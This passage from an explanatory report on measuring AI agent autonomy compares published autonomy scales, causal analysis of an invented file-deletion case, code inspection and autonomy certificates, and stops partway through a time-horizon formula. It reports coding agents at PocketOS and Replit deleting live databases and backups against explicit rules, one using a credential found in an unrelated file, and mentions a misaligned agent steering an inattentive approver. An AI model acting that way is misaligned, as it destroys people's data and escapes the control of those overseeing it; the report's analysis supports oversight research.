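# Measuring the autonomy of AI systems and tracing what they cause

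## What has to be measured

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. A person gives it a task in ordinary language. The system then generates a step, carries it out, reads the result and generates the next one. This may continue for minutes or hours, and nobody sets the steps in advance. Most of these steps are harmless. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of nearly a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. When an irreversible step destroys something nobody wanted to lose, the people involved tend to disagree about whether the agent "acted on its own".

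A 13-hour outage at Amazon in December 2025 led to a disagreement of this kind. The technology news site GeekWire reported both accounts. Four unnamed people had told the Financial Times that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to a cloud system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the cause was user error (misconfigured access controls) and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or with an engineer working by hand. A spokesperson told another news site, The Stack, that this was "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue", because Kiro asks for authorisation by default and the engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

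The two accounts hardly conflict, because in the same incident an engineer can give an agent too much access and the agent can then choose a destructive step. Amazon did not say in its statement whether Kiro chose the deletion. Each side seems to be referring to a different fact when it talks about autonomy.

Public bodies differ in much the same way. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental organisation's AI incident monitor, attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, said in September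 2026 that he would keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Ferguson added that AI companies had blamed runaway systems before, and that the logs had then shown those systems following their instructions. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS case doesn't fit this pattern well, because the agent broke explicit safety rules.

Nobody can settle such disputes while one word covers several facts, so it helps to pull the facts apart before measuring any of them.

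### Autonomy and its neighbours

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found that leading companies stress different properties. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while one of Anthropic's definitions has the language model directing its own process and tool use. Both definitions assume a good deal of autonomy, which makes them awkward for measuring it, because an agent that asks before every step would be close to a contradiction in terms. The tool-based definition at the top, which Anthropic adopted for its study of agents in use, only requires that a system has the means to act and leaves open how independently it does so.

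Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without people choosing or approving what it does. Published definitions are close to this but differ in ways that affect how to measure it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement". This makes it a developer's decision, which one can identify by examining the product before it runs. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes a capacity to act without external direction or control, which one can only measure by testing the system.

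Capability is how well a system can perform a task, regardless of who supervises it. Feng and colleagues explain that a system can be high in either capability or autonomy and low in the other. An agent that does very well on benchmarks has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a mediocre agent can run unattended on a simple, well-scoped job.

Agency is harder to define. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues take it to mean goal-directedness, the extent to which a system behaves as if it were trying to push the world in some direction. Their main criterion is whether the behaviour changes when its consequences change. For example, a man who runs his sprinkler because it makes the grass green would probably run it less if he had a type of grass that needed less water. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) defines agency more practically, as what a system can perceive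 and affect through its tools and data. An extra tool adds agency only if it widens what the system can accomplish on the task at hand. Together, these definitions make agency the reach of a system's goal-directed action.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the difference between agency and autonomy with an agent whose only tool is a calculator. If it runs in the background, working through large volumes of sums with no one watching, it has high autonomy but very little agency. An agent with many tools that stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a set of experiments on how people assign causes, uses the two terms almost interchangeably because autonomy was the only component of agency that its scenarios varied.

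Automation means that a machine carries out a procedure that people fixed beforehand. For example, a scheduled script might delete every file older than seven years. No one approves the deletions on the night the script runs, but whoever wrote the rule chose them. If an agent instead works out which files look unused and deletes those, no person has chosen them at any point. One of the seven definitions of AI agents that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare relies on this distinction, describing systems that work towards goals over time "without their behavior having been specified in advance".

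"Autonomous" also has a stricter sense, which concerns authority. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its behaviour. If an owner records goals for it and can still revoke or override them, the agent is "delegated", however well it manages by itself. By that standard the PocketOS agent was presumably not autonomous, since the company could have withdrawn its task at any time. This definition helps establish who could have stopped the agent, but not whether anyone took part in the nine-second deletion.

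### Self-directedness and self-sufficiency

Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, find two senses of autonomy in everyday speech, self-sufficiency and self-directedness. People call someone autonomous in the first sense if she can live independently and take care of herself, and they call a region autonomous in the second sense if it is free from outside control.

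An AI agent's freedom from outside control depends largely on who chooses its goals and means. A user who asks for a lower storage bill has set the goal. If the agent then picks which files to delete, it is self-directed only in its choice of means. Self-sufficiency is the ability to do the job without help, including when something unexpected happens. Bradshaw and colleagues mention other researchers who consider a machine autonomous only if it generates its own goals. They treat that view as a form of self-sufficiency, which is a little odd, since a system whose goals come from someone else is plainly under some outside control.

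A machine's freedom to act may not match its abilities. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Because failure would have been very expensive, a large team of engineers micromanaged them, which Bradshaw and colleagues call under-reliance. The opposite error is over-trust, where people let a machine operate freely in a situation it can't handle. Much of the dispute over Kiro could be framed as a question about over-trust. Answering it would require knowing both how much freedom the agent had and how competent it was at that particular job, and neither side's account covers both.

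Both qualities also depend on the task. Bradshaw and colleagues credit the household thermostat with an admirable degree of self-sufficiency and self-directedness inside the house, but it wasn't designed to work as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. A system's autonomy can therefore be judged only for a specific task and setting. Several groups have published autonomy scales, but a single ranking will always leave something out.

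### Three measurements behind one word

People who report on an agent's autonomy today have usually measured one of three things. Unaided capability is the hardest work a system can finish with no human help. Granted autonomy is what the design, permissions and settings allow a system to do without approval. Exercised autonomy is what a system in use does without human involvement. Unaided capability is roughly what Bradshaw and colleagues call self-sufficiency, while the other two are roughly the self-directedness a system is permitted and the self-directedness it shows in practice.

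Anthropic has figures on all three for Claude Code, its coding agent, from around the start of 2026. For capability, it cites an estimate by the evaluation organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The figures on what users granted show how often they changed the default settings, which require a person to approve each action. New users switched to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. In actual use, the agent worked for a median of about 45 seconds between starting and stopping, and one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes.

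The five hours measure how long a person would need, and the 42 minutes measure how long the model ran, so subtracting one from the other does not give the amount of unused autonomy. Anthropic warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable, though it does conclude that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. A better reason to keep the quantities apart is that they change separately. The longest stretches nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, and they grew smoothly across model releases, whereas capability alone would have produced a jump with each new model. Granted and exercised autonomy also differ. Experienced users grant the agent more freedom by approving more actions automatically, yet they also interrupt it more often, in around 9% of stretches against 5% for newcomers.

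*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) turns the difference between the first two quantities into a governance rule. It assigns every agent one level for what it can technically do and another for what it may do, and the first informs the second without determining it. That seems right, and the Mars rovers are an example. But the permitted level is also an incomplete measure, because "permitted" can mean two things.

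At PocketOS, an access token that an agent found allowed a deletion that its written rules forbade. According to Brinsa, the agent was working in a staging environment, which is a test copy of the live system, when it ran into a credential problem. It found the token, which was for the company's cloud provider, in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The backups were lost too. The company's founder told Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*) that a single call to the provider was enough. The provider's platform did not ask for confirmation. In a similar earlier case, described by Fortune (2025), a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, during a freeze on changes and against explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

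These agents went beyond their instructions but stayed within the access people had given them. Access is the better measure of granted autonomy because it determines what can happen without approval, so by that measure the agents did not exceed their autonomy. The instructions are evidence of what people wanted, and an assessor should record a broken instruction as a separate finding.

### A causal model of one loss

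All of this describes how an agent acts, and what it causes has to be measured separately. For example, an agent can delete a file without any human involvement and do no harm, because a copy exists.

The following case is invented. A user tells an agent to cut the firm's storage bill by 20%. The agent (1) lists the files by size, (2) judges an old archive to be unused, (3) deletes it and (4) reports the saving. The archive was the only copy of the firm's customer records. Some time earlier, an engineer had switched deletions to automatic approval. Had the system asked her by hand, she would have refused this deletion with probability 0.8. (Real losses can look much like this. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* concerns an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season.)

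A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each one depends on others. The variables here can all be 1 for "true" or 0 for "false", and an arrow means that one variable directly affects another:

- misjudgement of the archive → deletion
- automatic setting → approval → deletion
- engineer's yes, if asked → approval
- deletion → loss
- no other copy → loss

The arrows show what depends on what, and the equations add how. Approval is 1 if the setting is automatic or if the engineer says yes. The other two are products:

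deletion = misjudgement × approval

loss = deletion × no other copy

The product is 1 only if every factor is 1, so the loss happens only if the agent misjudges the archive, approval is automatic or given, and no copy exists.

An intervention can show what the automatic setting does by fixing that one variable by hand and leaving the other equations unchanged. Comparing firms that use the setting with firms that do not is less reliable, because careful firms may both insist on manual approval and keep more backups, and the comparison would mix up the two effects. Suppose the agent misjudges the archive in a fraction *m* of repeated runs of this task, and there is still no other copy. With the setting on automatic, the loss occurs in a fraction *m* of the runs. With the setting on manual, the engineer lets through only one in five of the mistaken deletions, so the loss occurs in a fraction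 0.2*m* of the runs. Switching from automatic to manual therefore removes four fifths of the risk, whatever *m* is.

An intervention of this sort is about runs in general, whereas a counterfactual is about what would have happened in the run that actually took place if something had been different. An assessor works it out by keeping everything known about that run, changing the one thing in question and recalculating. In this run the agent did misjudge the archive, so *m* drops out of the calculation. If the setting had been manual, the firm would have kept its records with probability 0.8 and lost them with probability 0.2. In a real incident that 0.8 would be hard to estimate, because nobody asked the engineer and there is no record of her answer. An assessor would have to estimate it from something else, such as how she had handled similar requests.

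The but-for test, which lawyers apply routinely, is the oldest use of counterfactuals in assigning blame. It counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The agent's misjudgement passes, because setting it to 0 in the model prevents the loss. The missing copy also passes, as does the user's request if it is added to the model, since the agent would never have touched the archive without a task. The automatic setting is less clear, because the test requires a yes or no and the model gives a probability of 0.8. The test also does not rank the causes it finds, and it fails in some cases with several causes, such as when either of two would have been enough alone.

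Even so, it clears up much of the Amazon dispute. If the Financial Times' sources are right about the plan to delete and recreate, the outage had at least two but-for causes, the agent's choice and the engineer's over-broad role, and showing that one was a cause doesn't rule out the other. Whether an analysis includes both depends on which variables the modeller chooses. Someone using a model with a variable for access rights but none for the agent's choice of step will always conclude that access was the problem. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agency, which they treat as relative to the "frame" defined by the chosen variables.

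### What an assessor has to find out

For the storage case, then, "did the agent act on its own?" breaks up into separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the next:

- How much did the product's design leave to the agent, and how much to the user?
- What could the agent do unaided, what did the firm's permissions let it do, and what did it do with no person involved?
- How far did the agent's actions depend on its instructions, and how much difference did they make to the outcome?
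- At which of the four steps did the run go wrong, given that the same agent might act differently a second time?
- The misjudgement, the automatic setting and the missing copy all contributed. How much of the responsibility belongs to each?
- Did the loss still reflect, in any sense, what the user, the engineer or the agent's designers intended?
- Does anyone have the knowledge and the control that would make it fair to hold them to account?
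- Who is liable in law, and which records would have to exist to prove it?

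## Rating an agent's design on an autonomy scale

An assessor of the storage case would start with the product's design. Several research groups have published scales for grading how much a design leaves to the agent, and most borrow from two older scales.

In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank described ten levels of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles. At the lowest level, the human does everything. Around the middle, the computer suggests one action and carries it out if the human approves. One level higher, it carries out the action unless the human vetoes it in time. At the highest level, the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

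SAE International, an engineering standards body, rates driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. As Kasirzadeh and Gabriel summarise the levels, the driver does everything at Level 0, gets help with one function at Level 1, and must stay engaged at Level 2 even though the car combines several functions. A Level 3 car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. A Level 4 car needs no driver under those conditions, and a Level 5 car needs no driver under any conditions.

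Sheridan and Verplank's scale mainly measures whether the human or the computer decides. The SAE levels also depend on where the car is driving and who takes over when something goes wrong. Scales for AI agents use different subsets of these criteria, which is one reason their ratings disagree.

### Counting what the user does

Feng and colleagues grade an agent by the role its user plays. To show that the role is a design choice, they keep the model, tools, computer and request the same at all five levels. The request is to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

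- L1, operator: the user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and completes lines of code.
- L2, collaborator: the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it directly, and they split the work. The user can take over the agent's share at any time.
- L3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and expertise as it goes. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over.
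- L4, approver: the agent contacts the user only when it can't go on alone, for example because it needs a password or a sign-off on a consequential action. It picks a format for the final document and asks for a yes or no, where an L3 agent would ask what the user wants from the document.
- L5, observer: the agent does the whole job. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

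Feng and colleagues define the "user" as whoever issues the request, which can be another AI agent. This helps when describing teams of agents, but it also means that an agent could earn a low autonomy grade by consulting its user before every step, even if it never consults a person. Someone interested in human oversight would have to trace the chain of requests back to a human.

The OECD's scale is shorter and applies to a single action instead of a whole working relationship. The OECD (2021) framework for classifying AI systems has four levels of "action autonomy", and Lassiter and Bent give definitions of them. With no action autonomy, a system makes recommendations and a human decides whether to act on them. With low autonomy, it proposes an action and waits for approval ("human-in-the-loop"). With medium autonomy, it acts unless a human stops it ("human-on-the-loop"). With high autonomy,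 it acts with no human involvement ("human-out-of-the-loop"). The OECD kept these levels in a February 2026 working paper on agents, according to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is* on the trade news site PPC Land.

In a worked example, the OECD (2022) rates the autonomy of credit-scoring systems as medium, presumably because a bank employee can step in. The OECD also records that people cannot opt out, but under a separate criterion that does not affect the autonomy rating.

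### Counting what the system does

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt the driving levels to agents in general. Their grades describe how much of the work a system can do without its "principal", the person or group it acts for:

- A.0: it can act only in the way the principal dictates.
- A.1: it can do one automated task, and everything else happens under the principal's direct oversight.
- A.2: it can do a range of tasks, but the principal has to stay engaged and be ready to take control.
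- A.3: it does most tasks independently and relies on the principal for critical decisions.
- A.4: it does every task independently in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it when those circumstances don't hold.
- A.5: it does everything without oversight or control.

These grades are a poor guide to how much damage an agent could do, so Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score that separately, as "efficacy". The score depends on how much control the agent has over its environment and what kind of environment it is. An agent that can only observe scores E.0 in any environment. An agent with an intermediate degree of control scores E.2 in a simulation, E.3 if humans have to carry out its suggestions, and E.4 if it acts directly on the physical world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the scores as rough heuristics and suggest that the weighting may need to change from one use to another.

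Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, ask who controls the flow of the program, meaning which piece of code runs next and when. The authors work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. Their five levels are easiest to see in five invented versions of the storage product:

- Simple processor: the model describes each file and the program prints the description.
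- Router: the model judges whether a file is old, and the program follows one branch or the other.
- Tool call: the model picks a function, such as "compress", and the file to use it on.
- Multi-step agent: the model decides after each step whether to continue and what to do next, using functions that the developers wrote.
- Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

These criteria don't include human approval, so a developer could add a confirmation prompt at any level without changing the grade.

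All of these scales describe an agent working on a task. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (Presgraves, 2026) also scores what a system does between tasks. Its levels run from 0 (dormant) through 1 (responds only when triggered), 2 (follows fixed rules or schedules), 3 (adapts to context) and 4 (self-directed) to 5 (sets and revises its own goals). Presgraves applies them to seven dimensions, including memory across sessions, tool use and goal formation. Each dimension gets an "Active" score for work the user started and an "Ambient" score for idle periods. To get an Ambient score of 4, a system must pass the Idle-Gap Test. The tester removes every prompt, schedule and outside event, then checks whether the system still does something that derives from its internal state.

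Presgraves scored six systems. The coding agent Claude Code averaged 2.29 when active and 0.57 when idle, and the general-purpose agent Manus averaged 2.43 and 0.71. Schedules triggered everything these two agents did while idle. Only Airi, a companion, passed the Idle-Gap Test, averaging 3.71 when active and 3.86 when idle.

Presgraves is an independent researcher who wrote the scale alone, built Airi, and was the only person to rate the systems. The paper discloses all this, but it's hard to put much weight on the top score. Airi's rating draws on about eleven months of use, while the others rest on public documentation. The claim that Airi is more autonomous when idle than when active depends on a single rating. Nine days after re-scoring all six systems, Presgraves raised that rating from 3 to 4. At 3, the idle and active averages would have been equal.

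Another difficulty is that the result of the Idle-Gap Test depends on which clocks count as triggers, since software needs something to set it running. Airi wakes on a timer. Presgraves argues that the timer only provides computing time, and that Airi's internal state determines what it does. According to the paper, a rater who rejected this argument would cap the affected scores at 2. If that applied to all six of Airi's Ambient 4s, its idle average would drop to 2.14, not far above the 1.86 of Hermes, an agent that runs on a nightly cycle. The distinction between working and idle periods still seems worth keeping, because when an agent starts its own work, there is no user request to compare the result with.

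### Grading the storage agent

The invented storage agent's grade depends on the scale, and so does the effect of the engineer's decision to approve deletions automatically. The grades below assume that the agent used functions its developers had written and that the user could have stopped it but wasn't watching.

| Scale | Engineer approves each deletion | Automatic approval |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | L4, approver | L4 by design, though this run looks like L5 |
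| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | A.3 | A.4 |
| OECD | Low | Medium on paper, high in practice |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Multi-step agent | Multi-step agent |
| Presgraves, between tasks | 0 | 0 |

Going back to manual approval would remove four fifths of the risk, yet only two of the five scales clearly register the change.

On Feng and colleagues' scale, an L4 product lets the user specify in advance which actions need approval. Turning off approval for deletions is arguably one way of using such a product, and the agent would still have stopped if it had needed a password it didn't have. It didn't need a password in this run, so the log would look the same as an L5 agent's.

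The OECD's medium grade requires a human who can step in. The user could in principle have stopped the PocketOS deletion, but it took nine seconds, which is too fast for a person "on the loop" to intervene in practice.

Mitchell and colleagues' grade is the same under either setting because the model picks the next step in both. If the agent wrote its own delete command instead of calling a ready-made function, it would count as fully autonomous on their scale, even if the engineer approved every command. Presgraves' idle score is 0 because the agent starts nothing after it has reported the saving. A nightly schedule would raise the score to 2.

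The efficacy score is also hard to assign. The agent makes lasting changes, so its control is at least intermediate, but Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix has no column for live software, which is a substantial gap for agents that mostly work on computers. The firm's storage isn't a simulation, no human carries out the deletion, and a file isn't a tangible object. The physical column is probably the closest, because they associate it with changes that nobody can reset, so the agent scores E.4.

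The OECD's scale is the most useful of the five for explaining this loss, because it grades single actions and a single action caused it. Mitchell and colleagues' scale would be more useful to someone who wanted to know what else the agent might have done. A grade means little unless the assessor also states the scale and the settings.

### Reading the grade from the code

The grades discussed so far depend on somebody's description of the product. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried to obtain them from source code instead. They read the orchestration code, the software that passes a model's outputs to tools, other agents or people. Because they never run the agent, the inspection needs few resources and can't do any harm.

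They tried this on applications that developers had built with AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for agents. They score two attributes under "impact" (the actions an agent can take and the environment it runs in) and three under "oversight" (how the code orchestrates the agents, whether it keeps a human in the loop, and how well people can observe what is going on). For each attribute, a rater searches the code for particular settings and reads off their values:

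| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Middle | Higher autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Running code is switched off | Switched off, but the agent has ready-made tools | Not switched off |
| Environment | Sealed container, no browser | Sealed container with a browser | Runs directly on the computer |
| Orchestration | At most one automatic round or reply | A limit above one | No limit |
| Human in the loop | Always asks for human input | Asks only about stopping, or the agents differ | Never asks |
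| Observability | A display for users | Logs | No logs |

For instance, every AutoGen agent has a "human_input_mode" parameter. If it is set to "NEVER", the agent won't wait for a person once it has started, so a rater scores the application "higher" on that attribute.

Three researchers scored ten applications. Eight scored "higher" on actions because their agents could run arbitrary code, and seven scored "higher" on environment. Seven never consulted the user. Only three let agents interact without limit, and all ten kept at least some logs. Cihon and colleagues conclude that developers mostly leave the framework's default settings alone, which would make those defaults a good target for policy. Their table doesn't fit this conclusion very well, though, because AutoGen runs code inside a container by default, yet seven of the ten applications were rated unconstrained.

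The raters agreed moderately well. Cihon and colleagues report a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.67 for orchestration and 0.65 for the human in the loop, but only 0.30 for actions, where developers' custom tools and additional frameworks made the code hard to judge.

The scores can be puzzling even where the raters agreed. Cihon and colleagues describe two of the applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, as each having one sub-agent that needs a human while the rest run without one. By the table of settings, this mixture should score "middle", but GraphRAG_Ollama scored "lower" and Dream Team scored "higher". A single grade for a team of agents evidently depends a good deal on which agent the rater has in mind.

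Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that code inspection cannot capture behaviour that only emerges in real settings, the adjustments an agent makes in response to its user, or the effects its actions have on its surroundings over time. It also leaves out whether the intended users are competent to supervise the agent. Cihon and colleagues ask, but do not settle, whether an agent that needs approval only after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that needs approval for every mouse click.

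Raters may also lack access to some of the mechanisms that make up an agent's autonomy. *Mind the Gap* (2026), an article about law and agents, lists these as system prompts (standing instructions to the model), permissions on outside services, sandboxing and orchestration code. Permissions may be stored with a cloud provider, separately from the code that a rater reads. For example, a rater who inspected only the orchestration code would presumably have missed the stray token at PocketOS.

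### Certifying a maximum level

Feng and colleagues consider code inspection a reasonable first step, but say it doesn't capture how an agent interacts with its user. They would rather test the agent while it runs and record the result in an "autonomy certificate", a digital document that sets the highest level at which the agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment.

The developer submits a working copy of the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. The idea comes from safety cases, in which a developer uses evidence to argue that a system is safe in a given setting. An outside body then runs its own private tests. Feng and colleagues suggest that this body could be a government institute, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. If the tests support the developer's case, the body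 issues a certificate, which stays with the agent's metadata so that other developers and agents can read it. A new tool or environment invalidates the certificate, and the developer has to apply again, although recertification might be faster for a minor update.

A certificate could help a tester decide what to examine. The tester would focus on long-term planning in an L4 or L5 agent, and on how an L2 or L3 agent decides when to ask for feedback. A certificate could also help people who combine agents from different developers. A team of only L1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of only L5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer or debug it.

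Feng and colleagues propose finding an agent's level through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help, and it counts as L5 if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Otherwise a standby user, who can be a person or another AI agent, approves or rejects its actions, as the user of an L4 agent would. If that isn't enough, the user adds advice of the L3 kind, and continues to increase their involvement level by level until the agent passes. The agent's level is determined by how much involvement it needed to pass.

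This makes sense for an agent that stops and waits for permission, since it can't finish alone. It works less well for a mediocre agent that never asks. That agent fails alone but passes once the user starts advising it, so it is rated L3, even though in ordinary use it would continue without advice. The procedure measures how much help an agent needs to do well, whereas the certificate is supposed to limit how far it acts without help. An agent that needs help but doesn't wait for it is probably the kind a certificate most needs to limit. Testers could fix this by also recording whether the agent goes ahead when nobody answers.

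### Objections to a single ladder

One objection is that autonomy varies with the task. The storage agent might get A.4 for compressing old log files but A.2 for deciding which customer records the firm still needs. Raters could respond by grading each function separately, as the SAE standard already does. In the passage that the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* reproduces, a car may have several features at different levels, and its level at any moment depends on which features are in use.

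That reply is less convincing for agents than for cars. A driving feature does a known job on known kinds of road, while an agent accepts any request a user can put into words, so separate grades would cover only the tasks that somebody thought to test. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have a better answer. They replace the single scale with a profile of each agent's autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality of abilities, although two profiles can be hard to rank.

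A different complaint is that the levels mix capability with permission. At A.3, a system relies on its principal for critical decisions, but this could be because it isn't good enough to make them or because nobody allows it to. The two situations call for opposite responses, and they get the same grade. The mixture is more explicit in a 2023 scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce. It runs from AI as a tool to AI as an agent, and higher levels of autonomy become attainable as systems grow more capable. (Its middle levels also have names that invite confusion. "Consultant" there means the AI, whereas for Feng and colleagues it means the user.)

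Feng and colleagues' design-based definition separates autonomy from capability, although the results of their assisted evaluation depend partly on capability. They also give a good example of how permission alone can mislead. Suppose an L5 agent can earn money on its own, and an L4 agent can do so once its user clicks "approve". A safety framework that tests only for unaided success would flag the L5 agent and pass the L4 agent, even though they pose much the same risk.

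Users can also change an agent's level through its settings. The engineer moved the storage agent from A.3 to A.4 with a single change, and the figures on Claude Code suggest that many users do something similar. The SAE approach handles this fairly well after the event, because the assessor grades the configuration that was in force at the time, provided that someone recorded it. Certifying an agent in advance is harder. A certificate sets a maximum, so it would have to reflect the most permissive setting that a user can reach. Many products would then carry a high certificate, and a firm would hold the same one whether it approved every deletion by hand or let the agent delete without approval. Renewal would be far too slow to solve this, because anyone can switch the setting in a second. A developer who wanted a low certificate would have to remove the permissive setting, and encouraging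 developers to do so may be the most practical use of the scheme.

Finally, most of the scales that count human involvement assume that it makes a difference. An agent is still rated L4, or low in action autonomy, if its approver says yes to everything without checking. Feng and colleagues list this rubber-stamping as an open problem for L4 agents, and add that a misaligned agent might exploit it by gradually persuading an inattentive user to approve riskier actions. Inspecting a design can't show how carefully people will use it. Even the fairly attentive engineer in the storage case would let through one mistaken deletion in five.

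### The case against fully autonomous agents

For Mitchell and colleagues, the purpose of having levels is to draw a line below the top one. They define fully autonomous agents as systems that can write and execute their own code "beyond predefined constraints", and their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The more autonomous a system is, the more control people have given up.
2. The more control people give up, the greater the risks to people.
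3. An agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override whatever human control remains.
4. Full autonomy has no clear benefit that would make up for this, and systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.
5. Developers should therefore not build fully autonomous agents.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that risk grows with autonomy. To support it, Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from research, industry surveys, case studies and news articles, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values, such as accuracy, privacy and safety. For each value, they judged how the risks change from level to level. For example, a model that can only make a tool call will pick the wrong tool when it makes a mistake, but a multi-step agent can base further steps on the mistake. Risks to privacy, safety and security all increase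 with autonomy, as do some benefits, notably assistance and efficiency.

The reasoning about what could go wrong is careful, and compounding errors are a plausible mechanism. But the analysis includes no measurements of how often harm occurs at each level, and no comparison of agents with people doing the same work. It therefore gives good reason to expect more kinds of failure at higher levels. It doesn't establish that the total harm is greater, especially for jobs that people also do badly.

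The premise about overriding control depends on what "fully autonomous" covers. Mitchell and colleagues point out that at the lower levels, developers control the code an agent can access and can, for example, block it from communicating with third parties. An agent that writes new code, however, may cause breaches that no one foresaw. Their table of levels puts any agent that creates and runs new code at the top, but their definition also requires that it do so beyond preset constraints. An agent that writes and runs code inside a sealed container is therefore fully autonomous according to the table but not the definition.

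Eight of the ten applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected let agents run arbitrary code, so they could already qualify under the broad criterion, and the argument would rule out much of today's agent software. The argument is easier to accept under the narrow criterion, but it then applies to far fewer systems. The narrow reading seems closer to what Mitchell and colleagues intend, because they object to "complete" freedom.

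People also dispute whether full autonomy has any benefits. Mitchell and colleagues mention some who think that complete agents would help us understand human intelligence or counterbalance human error and irrationality. Others hope that artificial general intelligence, which they expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems like climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues reply that humans should still keep some control over any such system that is built. This is a reasonable answer to the hopes about climate and hunger, which don't obviously require giving up control, but a weaker one to the point about human error, where human involvement is the supposed problem. Feng and colleagues describe a case where the information is so complex that a user who intervenes introduces mistakes the agent would have avoided.

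Mitchell and colleagues' main historical example supports the opposite conclusion. In 1980, computer systems falsely indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. People discovered the error by checking different warning systems against each other. The incident is strong evidence for having a person and an independent source of information in place before an irreversible act, but much weaker evidence for doing so when a mistake is easy to undo.

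Other researchers allow exceptions. Feng and colleagues think that careful development of L5 agents may be justified in a closed environment, such as a simulation, where the agent's actions don't affect the outside world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, citing Mitchell and colleagues, agree that full autonomy is not a desirable goal unless the system's effects are wholly contained, it is robustly aligned and its capabilities are significantly limited. Meeting all three conditions would be demanding. There is rather little disagreement about agents that act freely on the world, and the argument is mostly about whether a closed environment really contains the agent's effects.

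A more practical worry is that the line may be in the wrong place. A ban on the top level would not have helped the firm in the storage case, because its agent was one level below and used only functions that its developers had written. Mitchell and colleagues say that the risks of a semi-autonomous system depend on its tasks and on the nature of human involvement, so they don't claim that everything below the top level is safe.

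## Measuring what an agent can do unaided and what it is allowed to do

Grading the storage agent's design doesn't show how good the agent is at its work or how closely people watch it once it is running. Evaluators measure ability by giving agents tasks and checking the results. Supervision is harder to study from outside because the evidence is in records of real use, which mostly belong to the companies that sell the agents.

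### Timing tasks on people

The best-known measure of unaided capability is METR's time horizon. It describes an agent by the length of the tasks it can finish, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. METR assembles more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check the result.
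2. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another person four hours counts as a two-hour task. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, within a limit on time and on the amount of text it can generate. Reviewers then look for runs in which it got a good score by cheating.
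4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the predicted chance is one half.

The curve assumes that difficulty rises with the logarithm of a task's length, so going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from two to four. One way to write it is:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

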